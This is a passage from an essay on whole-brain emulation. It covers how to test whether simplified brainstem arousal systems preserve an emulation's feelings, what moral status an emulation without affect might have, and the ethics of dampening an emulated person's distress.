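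The same thing could happen with an emulation's emotions. Suppose a builder replaces the arousal nuclei with a few numbers, finds that the emulation responds oddly to pain, and trains an extra network until the emulation winces and cries out at the right moments. The training would remove the evidence of a fault but might not repair the fault. As a precaution, the builder could adapt the reviewers' control by scrambling the arousal signals and repeating the training. If the emulation then winces just as convincingly, its wincing is not evidence either way about whether the original signals were right.

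A faithful emulation's behaviour would come from circuits copied from the person, not from training on the behaviour itself. This would make it better evidence that the model has the right mechanism than the worm-fly hybrid's behaviour is, though it would still leave open whether the mechanism feels anything. Fly researchers are already working on models with untrained behaviour, as the title of *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) indicates.

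### Testing fidelity

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing an emulation at several levels. Some tests would compare its spike patterns with those of a biological brain. Others would examine its memory, language, movement, planning and social understanding, or its response to simulated drugs. The aim is to match the original person, not to score well, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

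Some of these tests are particularly well suited to checking the functions of the arousal nuclei. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out a sorting rule from feedback and abandon it when it stops working. An emulation with a fixed noradrenaline setting might keep using the old rule, as Yu and Dayan's model did when they halved its noradrenaline. Linssen and Koene also recommend comparing versions of a model that differ in one design decision. A builder could do this by giving the same tests to an emulation with a full locus coeruleus and to one with a merged signal.

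That comparison also avoids a problem with testing an emulation against the original person. Linssen and Koene expect uploading itself to change someone's personality, needs and goals, so they suggest testing immediately afterwards. If both versions have been uploaded, the upload can't explain a difference between them.

They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. They also assume that emulation will work and leave arguments about consciousness to others. Their tests could therefore show that an emulation resembles the person in every measurable way without showing that it feels.

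### Four further tests

Simulated lesions and drugs would test whether a simplified nucleus still has the right effects when the system is disrupted. An emulated mouse without noradrenaline should stay awake about as much as usual, but fall back asleep unusually soon after exposure to rat odor. An emulated person under propofol should usually regain consciousness when given physostigmine. A match would be weak evidence if the builder had already used these results to adjust the model. A model that represents the locus coeruleus as one number would fail tests of drugs that act on particular cells within the nucleus, because it doesn't represent those cells. Passing the tests would show that the signal has the right causes and effects, but not whether the nuclei only enable experience, as Koch holds, or help to make up feeling, as Solms holds, because both accept the biological results.

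Unmet needs allow a test more specific to affect. The builder could let the simulated body run short of water while the emulation was busy with something it enjoyed, then offer water that it could get only by, for example, taking a long walk or enduring mild pain. An emulation with working affect should put up with more to get water as its thirst grows, and should trade thirst against other needs in situations it has never met. One that says "I'm thirsty" but will put up with no more than before has probably lost something. However, Solms and colleagues' agent also ranks needs and acts on them, and whether it feels anything is disputed. LeDoux and Brown would attribute much of this behaviour to survival circuits that can work without feeling.

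Perturbational complexity, a measure that D'Andola and colleagues adapted for slices of ferret cortex, would test whether the simulated cortex responds as if awake. An emulation suits this method unusually well because the builder could run it twice from the same saved state, with the same random numbers, and give it a pulse in only one run. Any difference between the runs would be an effect of the pulse. Linssen and Koene warn that time steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire together artificially, so the builder would have to choose the step length carefully. But the evidence linking the measure to consciousness comes from people whose state doctors can check in other ways, and nobody knows whether the link holds for software. Integrated information theory implies that it doesn't hold for software on an ordinary computer. A high score also doesn't distinguish terror from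 calm, so an emulation could pass without feeling any emotion.

The most informative test may be to restore the full nucleus and ask the emulation to compare it with the merged signal. This resembles Chalmers's switching experiment, except that the two versions function differently, so the emulation has a chance of noticing. In each of 20 trials, the emulation would run with one version, chosen at random, and guess which it was. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would have only about a 2 per cent chance of guessing at least 15 correctly. A score that high would be good evidence that the emulation can detect the change, though it might be detecting slower reactions or poorer concentration rather than a change in what it feels.

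The emulation's later report would matter more than its score. Once the full nucleus was running again, the emulation might recall a conversation from the day before and say that it had called itself happy out of habit while feeling nothing. This would be better evidence than anything it said at the time, because the circuits that the merger might have damaged would be working again. But it would be relying on memories formed under the merged signal, and noradrenaline affects memory as well as arousal. If a feeling left only a weak memory, the emulation could later believe it had never occurred. If it remembered no difference, both versions might have felt the same, or neither might have felt anything.

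## How would simplified arousal systems change what is owed to an emulation?

What people owe a simplified emulation depends on how replacing its arousal systems has changed it. It may not be conscious, it may be conscious but have no affect, or it may have affect that differs from the original person's, such as a state of alarm that nothing in its situation can end. A builder who can't tell whether it still feels has to decide how to treat it anyway.

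### What each replacement might produce

The entries in this table are inferences from each theory, on the assumption that software on an ordinary computer can be conscious, which integrated information theory rules out.

| View | No consciousness | Consciousness without affect | Altered affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch | Leaving out the glutamate cells, or settings that never wake the cortex | Dropping signals that tell the cortex what is good or bad, such as dopamine's prediction error | A fixed setting that is too high or too low |
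| LeDoux and Brown | Settings that never wake the cortex | Unlikely while the cortex can represent the emulation as being in danger | Settings that give the cortex a false picture of bodily arousal |
| Panksepp | Settings that never wake the forebrain | Leaving out the emotion circuits | Settings that make one circuit respond too strongly |
| Merker | Replacing the periaqueductal grey along with the raphe | Keeping the maps of targets and actions but leaving out needs | Signals that let the wrong need win |
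| Solms | Fixing every precision | Impossible, because perception becomes conscious only through affect | Feedback that doesn't register when a need has been met |

Damasio would ask about the simulated body before the nuclei.

A permanent alarm could come from a fixed setting that is too high, but a feedback signal can produce one too. Suppose the signal m moves towards

h = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(m + T − 0.5)))

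where T is positive in danger, zero when nothing is happening and negative when there are clear signs of safety. A calm emulation sits at about m = 0.01. A threat of T = 0.3 drives m almost to 1. When the threat has gone and T is back to zero, m falls only to 0.99, because the alarm now sustains itself. To end it, T has to stay below about −0.18 for a while. A builder who modelled the response to danger but forgot the response to safety would have made an emulation that never calms down after its first fright. In rats, a separate group of locus coeruleus cells helps to end fear, and a single merged signal could easily lose its contribution.

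### Can a being without affect have moral status?

Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) illustrates this by contrasting a dog with a pile of pebbles. Kicking the dog wrongs the dog, while kicking over the pebbles may wrong whoever stacked them but not the pebbles themselves.

Many philosophers, from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer, have held that moral status requires the capacity to feel good or bad. On this sentientist view, an emulation without affect would have no moral status, even if it were conscious and could think well. An emulation with altered affect would still have moral status, and if it were in a constant state of alarm, it would have an urgent claim to help.

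Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, rejects this view with a thought experiment about "Vulcans", named after the *Star Trek* species. His Vulcans consciously perceive, think and act, but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They still have goals, such as advancing science or helping their families, because they judge these things important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour of driving, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human.

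Someone who doesn't share these intuitions may be more troubled by Chalmers's argument about people with a very narrow range of feeling. If such people matter as much as everyone else, it seems odd that removing their last trace of feeling would leave them with no moral status. If they matter less, some living people matter less than others because they feel less, which he also finds monstrous.

A sentientist can accept the sharp boundary. Even a slight capacity to suffer makes someone vulnerable to a kind of harm that is impossible without it, but it doesn't follow that people who feel more matter more. Chalmers's own view has a similar boundary, since he is inclined to give full moral status to any being that can consciously think and less to one that has only sensations.

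The philosopher Declan Smithies raises a harder objection, which Chalmers discusses at length. Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. It is conscious, but nothing seems to make its life go better or worse, so consciousness alone apparently isn't enough for moral status. Smithies thinks adding thought wouldn't help, because something can be good for a being only if the being could find it attractive, and a being without affect would be indifferent to everything.

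Chalmers replies that Vulcans aren't indifferent, since they want things. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and argue that either can occur without the other. But Chalmers accepts for the sake of argument that an unconscious being could also want things, and he is inclined to think that unconscious beings don't matter. He therefore needs to explain what consciousness adds, if not feeling. He suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. Sentientists have a simpler explanation, that things can go badly for a being because they can feel bad to it. But they then have to say that killing a thoughtful Vulcan with a life's work ahead of it does the Vulcan no wrong.

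An emulation that lost its affect would start out closer to a Vulcan than to the blob, because it would inherit the original person's plans and commitments. But it might not keep acting on them. Dopamine is important for motivation, so crudely replacing the cells that make it could leave an emulation that remembers wanting to finish a novel but no longer wants anything. The philosopher Luke Roelofs has proposed that moral status requires conscious states that motivate, whether or not they involve affect. On that view, an emulation that still wanted to finish the novel would have moral status even without affect, but would lose that status if it lost all motivation.

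Even if sentientism is true, we might owe something to an emulation without affect. The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) argues that a Vulcan's life may contain nothing good or bad in itself, but that the Vulcan may still be worse off than it would be with feelings. We would then have strong reasons to give it feelings if we could. They seem especially strong for an emulation, because the builder caused the loss and may still have the scan needed to reverse it.

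Some builders might prefer not to reverse it. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) argues that consciousness alone is liable to bring suffering, for which the designers are to blame. A sentientist who accepts this could leave out affect on purpose and then use the emulation as a tool without guilt. Chalmers foresees this reasoning about AI in general and warns that it could lead to a moral catastrophe if sentientism is false.

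### Treating an uncertain case

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes its principle that we should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, an emulated mouse would get the same protections as a laboratory mouse.

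Contrary evidence can overturn the assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives two examples. Electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest that the model isn't close to the original, and something like an epileptic seizure might mean that it probably wasn't conscious. Neither example helps much when a nucleus is missing. Crude settings can produce activity that looks like wakefulness, so an emulation that had lost its affect could pass both checks. Under Sandberg's rule, it would still get the benefit of the doubt. That is probably right, since wrongly protecting it would do much less harm than wrongly ignoring its pain.

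Sandberg also told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". An emulation stuck in a state of alarm because its builder simplified the locus coeruleus would be a clear example. It would be wrong to discount its distress because a modelling error caused it.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) asks when a being's possible sentience, meaning the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, should start to affect policy. Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. In Birch's view, it is negligent to make decisions that could cause a candidate to suffer without considering which precautions would be proportionate.

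Birch argues that a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse is a sentience candidate if it behaves in the ways that make the animal one. Sentience might depend on details too small to affect behaviour, but Birch thinks we shouldn't count on that. An emulation with a merged nucleus isn't quite the case Birch describes, because it doesn't copy every neuron, but the same reasoning applies if it behaves as the animal does.

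Under Birch's "brainstem rule", a neural organoid (a small piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells) also becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep–wake cycles. An artificial equivalent would count if it registered and prioritised the body's needs, coordinated responses to them, regulated arousal, and supported sleep–wake cycles.

This rule separates the possible replacements in an emulation by what they do, not by how many cells they include. A fixed setting does none of the four things. A timetable supports only sleep and waking. A feedback signal can also regulate arousal. If it also ranked several needs and guided the response to them, it could do all four with a few lines of code.

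However, a builder couldn't avoid responsibility by choosing the fixed setting, because the rule's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Birch treats a range of theories as realistic, from those that require parts of the prefrontal cortex found only in primates to those that require only the midbrain or something that works like it. Current organoids aren't candidates for sentience partly because they lack a brainstem to enable their cortical tissue to work, but a few numbers could enable an emulated cortex to work by keeping it awake. Simplifying the brainstem would therefore weaken the case for sentience on Solms's and Merker's theories but barely affect it on the cortical ones.

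The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban until 2050 on research that knowingly risks creating artificial experience. Birch thinks the proposal deserves debate but leans towards licensing, with an enforceable code of practice and independent review. Under either policy, a builder would need to explain their choice of arousal settings before switching on the emulation.

### Turning down distress

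Suppose an emulation of a retired nurse reports dread from the moment it starts running, although its virtual surroundings are safe. The builder doesn't know the cause, but can multiply the alarm signal by 0.2.

If the dread is real, doing so might stop most of it within seconds. Bostrom suggests that research on digital minds should follow something like the rules for animal experiments, which require pain relief where possible. Sandberg told Ars Technica that "virtual painkillers" might work far better than real ones, because a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Dread is harder to remove than pain from an injury, since no single input carries it. But this dread doesn't correspond to any threat in the nurse's surroundings, so the emulation has little use for it.

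However, the setting might reduce the signs of dread without reducing the dread itself. On Solms's theory, turning down the alarm signal should weaken the feeling, provided that the signal adjusts the emulation's confidence about its needs. On LeDoux and Brown's theory, it might calm only the simulated body while the cortex kept representing danger, much as people with amygdala damage can still feel fear.

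Clinicians have made the corresponding mistake with human patients. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after a brain inflammation. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she reported that having her airway suctioned had been frightening and painful, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it.

The emulation's memory may not show whether it suffered, either. *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* (2022) distinguishes drugs that relieve pain from drugs that stop patients remembering it, and notes that some sedated patients forget pain that was not fully relieved. Noradrenaline affects memory, so an emulation with its noradrenaline signal turned down could have a distressing day and later sincerely report that it had been peaceful.

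Distress is also a sign to the builder that something is wrong. Suppose that at full strength the dread causes one unit of suffering a day, and is so obvious that the builder would find and repair the fault in one day. Suppose also that the setting has a 90 per cent chance of cutting the feeling to a fifth and a 10 per cent chance of changing only its expression. The expected suffering is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 units a day, so the setting reduces total suffering only if the repair still happens within about three and a half days. If the chance that it controls the feeling is 50 per cent, the limit is less than two days. These numbers are invented, but they show how dulling distress can increase total suffering if it delays the repair.

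The builder could reduce this risk by recording the alarm signal at full strength while passing only a fifth of it to the rest of the brain. If Merker's or Panksepp's theory is right, though, the circuits that produce the signal might already generate feelings of distress.

The remaining objection is that the setting changes the person. A person can live with little distress. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, and has plenty of positive experiences. But the nurse was not like her, and a single setting might dull affection and grief along with the dread, as some antidepressants seem to. The emulation might then stop caring about people the nurse loved.

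Who controls the setting also matters. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, imagines an implant that lets someone else change a person's moods and personality by remote control, and argues that whether it is acceptable to put anyone in that position depends largely on how others can be expected to use the power. Sandberg suggested giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on. Chomanski doubts that officials would enforce such protections reliably, and proposes that emulations pay competing agencies to protect them and switch if the service is poor. But this only works if emulations mind being mistreated, and an emulation whose distress someone had turned down might see no reason to complain or leave.

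In the nurse's case, the best first step is probably to pause the emulation. If experience requires the program to be running, as is usually assumed, a paused emulation feels nothing, and the builder can look for the fault without a deadline. Testing a repair means running the emulation again, and turning the alarm down for those short runs seems justified. Reducing it permanently needs a stronger justification. The builder should ask the nurse before the scan, then ask the emulation twice, once with the alarm at full strength and once with it reduced, because dread might make it agree to anything and calm might make it indifferent. If all three answers favour the reduction, the objection that someone has changed the person against their will is much weaker.
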